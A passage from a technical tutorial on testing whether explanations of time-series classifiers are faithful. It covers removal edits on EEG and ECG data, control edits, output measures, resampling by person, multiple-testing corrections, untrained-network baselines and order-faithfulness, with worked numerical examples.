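| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.39 |

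Imagined speech accounts for much of the result. Without it, the mean would be 1.15, with 10 of 18 configurations above 1.

The test data came from only 2 people for BCI-IV-2a, 4 for mental arithmetic and 15 for imagined speech. Resampling these people gave an interval of 1.29 to 1.49 for the mean ratio, but Cao and colleagues warn that it describes stability within this small group and does not extend to new people. Resampling two people can produce only three different samples. The 27 configurations are also not independent, since they share the same recordings and networks.

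Matching also made the alpha edit weaker. The median λ was 0.12, 0.15 and 0.36 in the three datasets, so the typical matched edit left roughly 88%, 85% and 64% of the alpha amplitude in place. The matched ratio therefore describes the effect of weakening alpha a little, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

### Sensitivity, specificity and meaning

Cao and colleagues distinguish three claims that such experiments can support. Sensitivity means only that the latents change when someone edits the input. Specificity means that removing alpha changes them more than a range of other edits of the same size. A claim about meaning goes further and is about what a latent represents, for example that it is an "alpha feature". The matched comparison supports slightly more than sensitivity, because removing alpha had a larger average effect than one control, but a single control cannot establish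 specificity.

In the unedited recordings, the latents that responded most selectively to alpha removal had a slightly negative average correlation with the amount of alpha present (−0.073), and the correlation was negative in 23 configurations. The absolute correlation averaged 0.143, compared with 0.101 for equally active comparison latents. The selected latents were related to alpha, but most of them were not simple alpha detectors. The autoencoder also fixes the number of active latents, so one can become active only if another becomes inactive, and a change across the whole set may partly reflect these replacements.

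If a classifier's output changes after the tester removes the 10 Hz oscillation from the input, the classifier is sensitive to that edit. Saying that it flagged the input because of the oscillation is a more specific claim, which suggests that removing a different pattern of similar size would have changed the output less.

### A classifier that measures only energy

Distortion matching can fail even in a very simple case. One example is a classifier that flags a signal if its mean square exceeds 4.8 and ignores frequency. It flags the invented signal, which has a mean square of 5.08.

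Removing the 10 Hz wave gives a distortion of 0.5/5.08 = 0.0984, and removing the 32 Hz wave gives 0.08/5.08 = 0.0157. To make the distortions equal, the tester scales the 10 Hz edit by √(0.0157/0.0984) = 0.4, subtracting 40% of the wave and leaving an amplitude of 0.6. The table includes two other controls that use the 1 Hz wave.

| Edit | Distortion | Mean square | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.08 | Flagged |
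| Remove the 10 Hz wave | 0.0984 | 4.58 | Normal |
| Remove the 32 Hz wave | 0.0157 | 5.00 | Flagged |
| Subtract 40% of the 10 Hz wave | 0.0157 | 4.76 | Normal |
| Subtract 8.4% of the 10 Hz wave | 0.0007 | 5.00 | Flagged |
| Subtract 33.3% of the 1 Hz wave | 0.0984 | 2.58 | Normal |
| Subtract 5.7% of the 1 Hz wave | 0.0029 | 4.58 | Normal |

When both edits distort the input equally, the 10 Hz edit flips the classifier's output and the 32 Hz control does not. The classifier still does not respond specifically to 10 Hz, so a tester who relied on this comparison alone would reach the wrong conclusion.

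Two edits that cause equal distortion can remove different amounts of energy. If a wave contributes P to the mean square, subtracting a fraction λ of it produces a mean squared difference of λ²P but lowers the mean square by (2λ − λ²)P. Subtracting 40% of the 10 Hz wave therefore lowers the mean square by 0.32, four times as much as the 32 Hz control does. Lowering it by only 0.08 requires subtracting about 8.4% of the 10 Hz wave. The mean square is then 5.00 after either edit, and neither flips the output. No scaling makes these two edits equal in both distortion and energy removed, unless both are scaled to zero.

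The result of the EEG study also depends on how one measures the size of an edit. When Cao and colleagues divided the responses to the full-strength filters by the distance each filter had moved the signal, the average ratio was 1.32. When they divided by the spectral energy removed, it was 0.28, and no configuration was above 1. They caution that neither calculation tests the same thing as direct matching, because the edits themselves remain unequal. Still, someone who reported only one of these ratios could make alpha look either more or less important than the control band.

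Both 1 Hz controls flip the energy detector's output while leaving the 10 Hz wave unchanged, which immediately shows that the detector is not responding specifically to that wave. One control subtracts a third of the 1 Hz wave to match the distortion of the full 10 Hz removal, and the other subtracts 5.7% to match the energy removed. They also allow the 10 Hz removal to stay at full strength. The scaled edit leaves a 10 Hz wave with an amplitude of 0.6, which still counts as present under the definition written for the invented signal, so that edit is not a removal. Where possible, it is better to find a control as large as the removal than to shrink the removal to fit a weak control.

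The tester therefore needs several controls, matched in more than one way. The 10 Hz wave helps push this signal over the threshold, but any other wave with the same energy would too, and an explanation that names only the 10 Hz wave leaves that out.

### When the edited signal is unfamiliar

Even a perfectly matched edit can produce an input unlike any in the training data. If every training signal contained a 10 Hz wave of some strength, training did not constrain how the classifier responds to signals without one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation. The output still shows how the classifier responds to the edited signal, but it may be weak evidence of what drives its decisions on ordinary signals.

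Distortion measures only how much an edit changes a signal, so it cannot show whether the edited signal is unlike the training signals. Shifting the 10 Hz wave by a sixth of a cycle changes the invented signal exactly as much as removing it. If the training signals contain 10 Hz waves that start at all points of the cycle, the shifted signal is ordinary, but the signal without the wave is unlike any of them.

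Several methods measure how unusual an edited input is. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses kernel density estimation, which estimates how common series like each edited one are among the originals. It also uses maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of series. Because this second measure compares collections, it can show that an editing method tends to produce unusual series, but not whether a particular edited series is unusual. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an edited image lies from its nearest neighbour in the activations of the network under test. This suits a removal test because it measures whether the input is unusual for that network. A tester can compare the result with the same distance calculated for unedited recordings that were not in the training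 data.

Picard and colleagues compared ways of replacing the important parts of photographs, including noise, constant values and local averages. Replacements that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data, and none of the existing methods they tested did well on both counts. Filling the gap with a generative model did not solve the problem. When they gave the network images made entirely of replacement material, it still confidently predicted some class for most methods, so a blank patch or noise is not necessarily neutral. Their own replacement is an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer has zero activation. It improves the trade-off, but the tester needs access to the network's internals and has to make a new image for every network.

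Generative models can make edits more realistic, but they bring the difficulties described in the previous section. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) adds that the tester loses precise control over the edit.

### ROAD: a less conspicuous replacement

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied tests that delete the pixels an explanation ranks as important, including ROAR, which retrains the classifier after the deletion. They found that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. A network trained only on the outlines of deleted regions from a set of small photographs reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the complete photographs. They developed a replacement for ROAR called ROAD (Remove and Debias), which needs less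 computation.

ROAD makes the deleted region hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

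This made the tests more consistent. Deleting the most important pixels first should rank explanation methods in the same order as deleting the least important first. The rank correlation between the two was 0.01 with a constant fill and no retraining, and 0.58 with ROAD. Retraining also changed the rankings much less than before, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

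The saving depends on neighbouring pixels in photographs being nearly alike. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) concludes that ROAD applies only to images. In a time series, the direct equivalent would draw a slightly noisy straight line across each gap, erasing every oscillation there, including the one under test. The spectral interpolation described earlier is a closer counterpart, because it fills a frequency band instead of a stretch of time.

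ROAD does not remove the influence of shape completely, even for images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring an explanation's map of important pixels usually improved its ROAD score. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, so it cannot have made the explanation more faithful.

### F-Fidelity: a classifier accustomed to gaps

Another approach is to train the classifier on similar edits before the test. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) continue training a copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts set to zero, by default up to 10% of the values. They then remove a random half of the parts that an explanation ranks as important and average the results over 50 random choices. Each removal is also limited to 10% of the input, so the copy has already been trained on gaps of this size.

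Their measurements show why time series need some such precaution. They masked random values in data for detecting faults in boilers, without regard to any explanation, and recorded the accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Version | Nothing masked | 5% masked | 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Original | 80.1 | 67.8 | 61.5 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Copy with extra training | 77.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
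| Convolutional (CNN) | Original | 82.2 | 68.9 | 57.9 |
| Convolutional (CNN) | Copy with extra training | 86.4 | 74.0 | 63.9 |

When a random tenth of the values was masked, the original networks' performance fell by about 19 and 24 percentage points. A tester who masked a tenth of the values because an explanation named them could easily mistake a drop of that size for evidence that the explanation was right. The extra training helped the recurrent network a good deal but hardly helped the convolutional network, which still lost 22.5 points. A recurrent text classifier lost under 3 points from the same masking even without extra training, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models that are already this robust.

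The F-Fidelity paper tested its method by adding more and more noise to a reasonable explanation, which produced a series of explanations in a known order of quality. On a dataset of human movements with a convolutional network, plain removal largely reversed the correct order, while F-Fidelity recovered it exactly, as did a simpler version that removed random parts without any extra training. On the boiler data, the extra training sometimes improved the results further.

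The method requires training data and the ability to train the network, so a tester who can only send inputs to a classifier and receive outputs cannot use it. More importantly, the result applies to the copy and may not hold for the original. In a test on images, heavier masking during the extra training made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original. To adapt the method to an oscillation, the tester would naturally train the copy on signals with random frequency bands removed. The copy might then learn to depend less on any one band, including the one named in the explanation. The tester should at least check that the copy and the original respond alike to unedited signals and to small edits.

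### Effects that differ by class

The same edit may affect one class but not another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, using four datasets, two kinds of network and five methods for ranking time points by importance. They altered time points in order of importance, using six kinds of replacement and a range of constant values. Their score compares the effect of altering the least important points first with that of altering the most important first. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

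The averages hid large differences between the classes. On the FordB dataset, with one of the networks, signals from one class barely responded to any of the six replacements, while responses from the other class varied widely. On the similar FordA dataset, one combination of methods had an average score of 0.205. Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty of half the gap between the two class scores, which lowered this score to −0.001. When the classes are equally large, the result is the lower of the two class scores, so here one class showed no effect and the other scored about 0.41.

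They suspect that networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes. If flat stretches are typical of healthy machines, setting part of a healthy recording to zero may only make it look healthier, even if that part was important. The constant that worked best varied between datasets and networks, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The energy detector shows another way a class difference can arise. Removing a wave from the invented signal always lowers its mean square, so the edit can turn a flagged signal into a normal one but never the reverse. In a test on equal numbers of flagged and normal signals, at most half would therefore flip.

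Large differences also appear in artificial data, as Baer, Grau and colleagues found in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). Each series was noise with one added pattern, such as a short sine wave, and the two classes differed only in the pattern's strength or length. Because the researchers knew where the pattern was, they could check directly whether an explanation pointed to it. By that standard, the explanations were better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but the removal-based score favoured the other class in six of eight.

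This disagreement shows that a removal effect can depend heavily on which class the tester examines, even when both classes contain the same kind of pattern. It doesn't show which score was wrong, because a network may base its decision on part of a pattern, such as its edges. An explanation that marks only the edges would then be faithful but miss most of the pattern.

Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class separately and trying several kinds of replacement, including ones that push the classifier towards different classes. Reporting by class requires enough recordings from every class, and each extra kind of replacement requires another round of edits and classifier runs. Calculating the penalty adds almost no work because it uses scores the tester already has.

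### Choosing the controls

The tester should choose the controls when defining the concept, before seeing any outputs. Four kinds of control are useful for an oscillation, and they detect different faults.

**Other bands.** The tester removes or weakens bands of the same width elsewhere in the spectrum. At least one should have more power than the target band, so that a control edit can remove as much power as removing the whole target does. If the output changes after one of these edits, the classifier may use that band, but if it changes after most of them, the classifier is probably reacting to lost power or to filtering in general. For a rhythm that isn't sinusoidal, the control bands should avoid its harmonics, which are part of the concept.

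**Randomizing the phases** changes the timing of the oscillation but keeps the power at every frequency the same. In a Fourier transform, the tester turns each coefficient in the band by 60 degrees, forwards or backwards at random, and turns its mirror coefficient the opposite way. Whatever the random choices, this distorts the signal exactly as much as removing the band does. If the output changes only when the oscillation is removed, distortion alone is not the cause. However, the energy detector passes this control because the mean square stays at 5.08, so the tester also needs controls in other bands. Scrambling the phases can also smear out brief bursts and change the shape of a rhythm with harmonics, so the tester should measure the concept again afterwards.

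**Random segments.** For a concept with a location, such as a burst or an epileptic spike, the tester applies the same edit to randomly chosen stretches that do not contain it, matching the real targets in number and length. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev did the equivalent for video by deleting random nodes from their graphs. Removing a quiet stretch often distorts the signal less than removing a spike, so the tester should prefer stretches with other strong activity. This control also helps with the out-of-distribution problem, because the filled gaps and the joins at their edges are much the same in both edits.

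If removing an oscillation changes the output, restoring it should change the output back. Putting the identical wave back into the invented signal recreates the original, so it can only reveal a programming error. The tester should add a 10 Hz wave that starts at a different point in its cycle, or add one to real recordings that lack it. A flat or noisy background is a poor starting point. Picard and colleagues found that when a test builds up an image from replacement material alone, 80% of the score comes from strongly out-of-distribution inputs.

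A control that restores the 10 Hz wave needs to be compared with one that adds a different wave. After the tester removes the 10 Hz wave, adding a 10 Hz wave with a different phase brings the mean square back to 5.08, and the energy detector flags the signal again. Adding a 20 Hz wave of the same amplitude instead has the same effect, even though the signal then contains no 10 Hz oscillation.

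## Measuring the change in the classifier's output

Several measures can quantify how far the classifier's output for an edited recording differs from its output for the original, and one can show that the removal had an effect when another shows none.

### Four measures

A neural-network classifier usually computes a raw score called a logit for each class. It then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

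p(class c) = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(z_k)

To test the explanation "flagged because of the 10 Hz oscillation", the tester can record:

- whether the predicted class flips from "flagged" to "normal"
- the drop in the probability of "flagged"
- the drop in the logit difference, which is the logit for "flagged" minus the logit for "normal"
- the log-ratio, log₂(original probability / edited probability), which is 1 when the edit halves the probability

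With two classes, the logit difference equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "flagged". A tester who sees only probabilities can therefore calculate it, unless the classifier rounds them.

The table shows four invented edits. The first three lower the logit difference by the same amount.

| Logit difference | Drop in logit difference | Probability of "flagged" | Drop in probability | Log-ratio | Flip |
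|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 5 | 0.99995 to 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.01 | No |
| 2 to −3 | 5 | 0.881 to 0.047 | 0.833 | 4.2 | Yes |
| −3 to −8 | 5 | 0.047 to 0.0003 | 0.047 | 7.1 | No |
| 0.3 to −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.574 to 0.475 | 0.099 | 0.27 | Yes |

In the first row, the logit difference is so large that halving it barely changes the probability and doesn't flip the class, and the log-ratio is close to zero. In the third row, the log-ratio is very large because the probability was already small. In the last row, the logit difference was already close to zero, so a slight change was enough to flip the class.

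*Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The natural logarithm of the probability changes by only 0.01, but the logit difference changes by 9.2.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare measures of the change in a network's output in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, for experiments that replace numbers inside the network with numbers from a run on another input. They recommend calculating several measures, and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. The logit difference was still a standard measure for such experiments in late 2026, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

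The logit difference can also mislead, because an edit that damages the whole input may push a confident classifier towards equal probabilities, which lowers the logit difference even if the named concept is irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the individual scores as well. In a removal test, the control edits also help to detect such damage. A single logit is not a good substitute for the difference, because adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

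### A confident image classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) measured the same edits in several ways. The classifier sorted photographs into 70 families of aircraft. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations, chose eight latents and took the 50 image patches that activated each latent most strongly. Each edit blurred one of these patches or a larger area around it, and the controls blurred a random patch or area of the same photograph.

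One latent responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s. The logit difference in this table is between the correct class and the incorrect class with the highest logit.

| Blurred area | Drop in logit difference | Drop in probability | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected patch | 1.395 | 0.002 | 0% |
| Random patch | 0.154 | 0.003 | 0% |
| Larger area around the selected patch | 5.693 | 0.139 | 4% |
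| Larger random area | 1.016 | 0.035 | 2% |

Blurring the selected patch changed the logit difference nine times as much as blurring a random patch, but it changed the probability no more than the random blur did. Some of the ninefold difference may come from the size of the edits, because Sharma did not match how much the two blurs distorted the image, and blurring plain sky changes an image little.

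Flip rates also varied between latents with similar effects on the logit difference. For a latent that responded mainly to the fairings under the wings, blurring the larger area lowered the logit difference by 6.294, only slightly more than for the landing gear. But it flipped 54% of the predictions, compared with 4% for the landing gear. The classifier was probably less confident about the fairing photographs before they were blurred.

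### Single recordings and averages

To explain why the classifier flagged a particular recording, the tester needs to measure the effect of removing the concept from that recording. An average describes the classifier's behavior on a whole set, and large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in it.

Suppose a classifier flags a signal if it contains a 10 Hz wave or a 20 Hz wave, but not both. Removing the 10 Hz wave changes the output from "flagged" to "normal" if the signal has no 20 Hz wave, and from "normal" to "flagged" if it has one. In a set with equal numbers of these two kinds of signal, every output flips, but the causal concept effect is zero because it is an average and the changes cancel out.

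The same problem arises with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input feature varies. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) points out that such a plot can be flat when the feature raises the output for half of the examples and lowers it for the others. Analysts can reveal this difference by drawing a separate curve for each example. In a removal test, each curve has just two points, with and without the concept, so the tester can plot the change for every recording. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) likewise reports the full distribution of its effects, which shows that a few unusual images do not account for the average.

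Averaging the absolute changes in the output keeps increases and decreases from canceling out. But absolute changes are never negative, so even harmless edits will produce a positive average. The tester must therefore compare the average absolute change after removing the concept with the average after the control edits.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Flattened Tokens*, found that removing a frequency component from EEG recordings can have opposite effects on different classes. Their network identified whether a person was imagining moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. They divided each recording into overlapping half-second pieces and removed one 2 Hz-wide component at a time from every piece. Removing the component around 11–13 Hz had the largest effects. It strongly lowered the probability of the correct class for the tongue and moderately lowered it for the feet,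 but raised it for the right hand. The average drop across all four classes was 1.66 percentage points, which does not show the rise for the right hand.

### A worked example with 100 recordings

Imagine that a classifier flags all 100 recordings in a test set, and an explanation attributes this to a 10 Hz oscillation. The tester removes the oscillation completely, then makes a weaker, scaled removal with the same distortion as a control edit in another band. The average probabilities of "flagged" are:

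| Edit | Mean probability | Drop | Log₂ ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | – |
| Full removal | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| Scaled removal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Control edit | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The scaled removal lowers the classifier's output by 0.20 and its matched control lowers it by 0.05, so the excess is 0.15. In log-ratios, the excess is log₂(0.85/0.70), or 0.28. The tester should also report the result of the full removal, since the scaled removal leaves part of the oscillation in place.

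The log-ratio depends on which class the tester follows. Full removal raises the probability of "normal" from 0.10 to 0.60, a log-ratio of −2.58, while the same change gives 1.17 for "flagged". The logit difference has the same size for either class.

The means also leave out how the effect is spread over the recordings. Suppose every original recording has a probability of 0.90. After full removal, a mean of 0.40 could arise in either of these ways:

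| Probabilities after full removal | Drop in the mean | Flips | Log₂ ratio of the means | Mean of the log₂ ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 0.40 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 50 at 0.79 and 50 at 0.01 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.17 | 3.34 |

The last two columns differ in the second case because very small probabilities dominate an average of logarithms. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff report the effects for CausalConceptTS as means of log-ratios, as in the last column. A tester who reports log-ratios should state which calculation they used.

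### Resampling people

An excess of 0.15 could be partly due to which recordings happened to be in the test set. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing a new set of the same size from the data at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the excess. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the excess.

When one person supplies many recordings, the tester should sample by person and keep all of each person's recordings together, because recordings from the same person tend to be alike. In two EEG datasets, *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could identify the person from the foundation models' internal features with a balanced accuracy of 88% to 99%.

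Suppose the 100 recordings come from ten people with ten recordings each. The control edit lowers every probability to 0.85. The scaled removal lowers it to 0.10 for two people and to 0.85 for the other eight. The mean after scaled removal is still 0.70 and the excess is still 0.15, but all of the excess comes from those two people's recordings.

| What the tester resamples | 95% interval for the excess |
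|---|---|
| 100 recordings | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| 10 people | 0 to 0.38 |

About 11% of the resamples of people include neither of the two who responded, so the excess in those resamples is exactly zero. The first interval is too narrow because it was computed as if ten similar recordings from one person were independent.

Su and colleagues found an average drop of 1.66 percentage points, with an interval of 0.44 to 3.14 from resampling their nine participants. They trained nine networks, each without one participant's data, and tested each network on the participant left out. The interval therefore reflects differences between networks as well as between people. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff resampled individual samples rather than participants, so their intervals may be too narrow where one person supplied several samples.

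### Testing several concepts

A tester who examines many concepts will probably find at least one apparent effect by chance. If 20 concepts have no effect and each is tested independently at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of even one false positive. For m concepts, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Functional Connectivity-Guided Band Selection for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) uses this correction when comparing its choices of EEG bands with random ones.

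The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm–Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 · i/m, where m is the number of concepts tested, and accepts the concepts with the i smallest p-values. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.038 and 0.2, Holm–Bonferroni accepts two concepts and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) also limits the expected share of false positives in tests of concept importance, using a different statistic.

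Scanning a spectrum also counts as testing many concepts. Su and colleagues singled out 11–13 Hz because it had the largest effect, so their interval for that component probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Reporting the best of several output measures causes the same problem.

The tester should therefore choose the main measure and the criterion for passing before running the classifier. For the invented recordings, the criterion could be an average excess of at least 0.10, with a 95% interval from resampling people that lies entirely above zero. The minimum is there because even a trivial effect can be statistically significant in a large enough dataset. The excess of 0.15 meets the minimum, but its interval reaches zero if only two of the ten people respond.

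### Retraining the classifier

Training a network usually starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so retraining on the same data produces a different network. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* whether TCAV explanations stay consistent when a network is retrained. Their network detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 10-second stretches of ECG, with an AUROC of 0.976 on patients outside its training data. The data came from 84 recordings, each about a day long.

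The researchers tested three concepts at three depths in the network, giving nine results. The concepts were irregular timing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal beats, and how close a stretch was to a change of rhythm. Irregular timing is typical of atrial fibrillation, so a concept vector might simply separate the two classes. The researchers therefore rebuilt the vectors using only stretches without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed direction, one lost significance, and one gained it.

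They then trained four more copies of the network and repeated the analysis with the restricted vectors. The table gives the number of networks with each result:

| Concept | Depth | Positive | Negative | Not significant | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Unstable direction |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
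| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Unstable direction |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Unstable direction |
| Rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicated |
| Rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Unstable direction |

The paper reports that three combinations replicated, two were inconclusive and four had an unstable direction. But its rule for replication requires a significant result in all five networks, and the middle-depth result for rhythm change was significant in only four. Under that rule, two combinations replicated and three were inconclusive.

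The rule for instability was easier to meet, because it required only one significant result in the opposite direction to the original network's. However, all four unstable combinations had at least two. Jennah and colleagues warn that testing five copies of one network on one dataset can show that such reversals happen, but not how common they are.

TCAV vectors also vary because analysts choose example inputs at random. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) report in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that this variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. More examples would not remove the differences between retrained networks. Even when Jennah and colleagues repeated each analysis 200 times with new samples, a result that looked stable in one network could reverse in another.

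The researchers tested associations inside the networks and did not remove irregular timing or abnormal beats from any recording, so the reversals don't show that removal effects would also reverse. But a removal test also measures one trained network, and its result could change if the network were retrained.

Whether the tester needs to retrain the classifier depends on the claim. If the claim explains the output of a classifier that a hospital already uses, the tester should test that classifier, and results from retrained copies cannot refute the explanation. A broader claim, such as "networks trained on these data rely on the 10 Hz oscillation", requires the same removal test on several retrained networks. The tester should report the effect for each network, because an average could again hide effects in opposite directions.

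### Comparison with an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The scans appeared to show brain activity related to the photographs because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar check, and recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if it gives an equally good result, the trained network's result is not evidence of anything learned in training.

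In one experiment, researchers used 1,000 sentences from film reviews to train linear classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews, based on the activations of each layer of BERT, a language model. The classifiers for every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers for the same layer in 100 models with random weights. A second experiment, on parts of speech, helps explain why. Much of the information was already present in the model's representation of individual words and survived passing through random layers.

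A removal test can produce the same kind of misleading result. Removing one frequency may change an untrained network's output more than removing another, either because of the length of the network's filters or because one removal changes the input more. These changes in output are real, but training did not cause them.

To make the comparison, the tester runs the original, edited and control recordings through B untrained networks and calculates the same statistic T for each. The paper's p-value is

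p = (1 + number of untrained networks with T at least as large as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 untrained networks match or exceed the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The excess drop in probability is a poor choice for T. Untrained networks often give every class a similar probability, so their probabilities may barely change even if the networks are sensitive to the edit. A better statistic starts with the absolute change in the logit difference, because the labels "flagged" and "normal" are arbitrary for an untrained network. The tester can divide this change by the standard deviation of the network's logit differences on the original recordings, then subtract the equivalent figure for the control edit.

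As a related check, Su and colleagues trained their nine networks again with shuffled training labels. These networks classified new people's recordings with 26.1% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing a frequency component changed the probability of the correct class by 0.14 percentage points on average, ignoring direction, compared with 0.41 for the properly trained networks. Networks that had learned nothing useful about the task therefore still showed about a third of the average response. The gap between the two averages may partly reflect lower confidence in the networks trained on shuffled labels, and comparing logit differences could help check this.

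## Testing explanations that rank several concepts

Many explanations list several concepts in order of importance. C-SHAP, for example, scores each component of a signal. To test such an explanation, the tester removes the concepts one at a time, measures the effect of each removal and compares the order of the effects with the order in the explanation.

### Comparing the claimed order with the measured order

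Suppose a set of signals contains four oscillations, and an explanation gives each one a weight for the "flagged" class. The tester removes each oscillation separately, always starting from the original signals. The effect in this table is the average drop in the logit difference after the removal, minus the drop after a control edit.

| Oscillation | Weight in the explanation | Claimed rank | Measured effect | Measured rank |
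|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.45 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 32 Hz | 0.30 | 2 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 20 Hz | 0.15 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 1 Hz | 0.10 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The Spearman rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. For n concepts without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a concept's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

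The explanation puts the wrong oscillation first, even though a score of 0.8 looks like good agreement. It would have scored the same if it had swapped only the two least important ones, so the tester should report separately whether the top concept is right. Four concepts are also too few for a convincing correlation. Four of the 24 possible orders score 0.8 or more, so a random order does at least this well one time in six. Only a perfect match, with a probability of 1 in 24, would be significant at the usual 5% level.

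The measured order can depend on the size of the edits. Full removals show which oscillation contributes most to the output for these signals, while edits that distort the signal equally show which one the classifier is most sensitive to. The tester must also decide whether to rank effects by signed value or by size alone. An oscillation whose removal raises the "flagged" score comes last by signed value but may come first by size.

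### Order-faithfulness

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, turn this comparison into a formal requirement. An explanation method is order-faithful if, for any two concepts C₁ and C₂,

S(C₁) > S(C₂) exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

S is the method's expected score for a concept, and CaCE is the causal concept effect. In the example, the method orders five of the six pairs of oscillations correctly but still fails because it places 10 Hz above 32 Hz.

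The scores don't have to be proportional to the effects. A method that gave the four oscillations almost equal weights would pass if it ranked them correctly, even though the largest effect is 29 times the smallest. Gat and colleagues therefore present order-faithfulness as a necessary condition for faithfulness. Their definition uses signed effects, so a concept that strongly lowers the output ranks below one that has no effect.

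They also prove that no method based only on observed data can be order-faithful in every situation. The proof uses two situations in which the data look the same, but a hidden factor reverses the order of two concepts' effects on the model. Any such method gives the same explanation in both, so it must be wrong in one.

By contrast, they prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if those counterfactuals produce, on average, the same output as a true intervention. A filter that also removes a neighbouring oscillation may not meet that condition.

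### TimeSAE: bounded errors in time series

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies order-faithfulness to time series. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the signals instead of on a network's activations, so it needs only the inputs and outputs of the model it explains. To alter a concept, it encodes a signal, changes the activation that represents the concept and decodes the result.

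Their theorem makes two assumptions about a model f:

- Rebuilding a signal without an edit leaves the model's output almost unchanged.
- After an edit, the output differs on average by at most ε from the output that a perfect intervention would give.

If ε is small enough, a concept with a larger causal effect than another also has a larger estimated effect.

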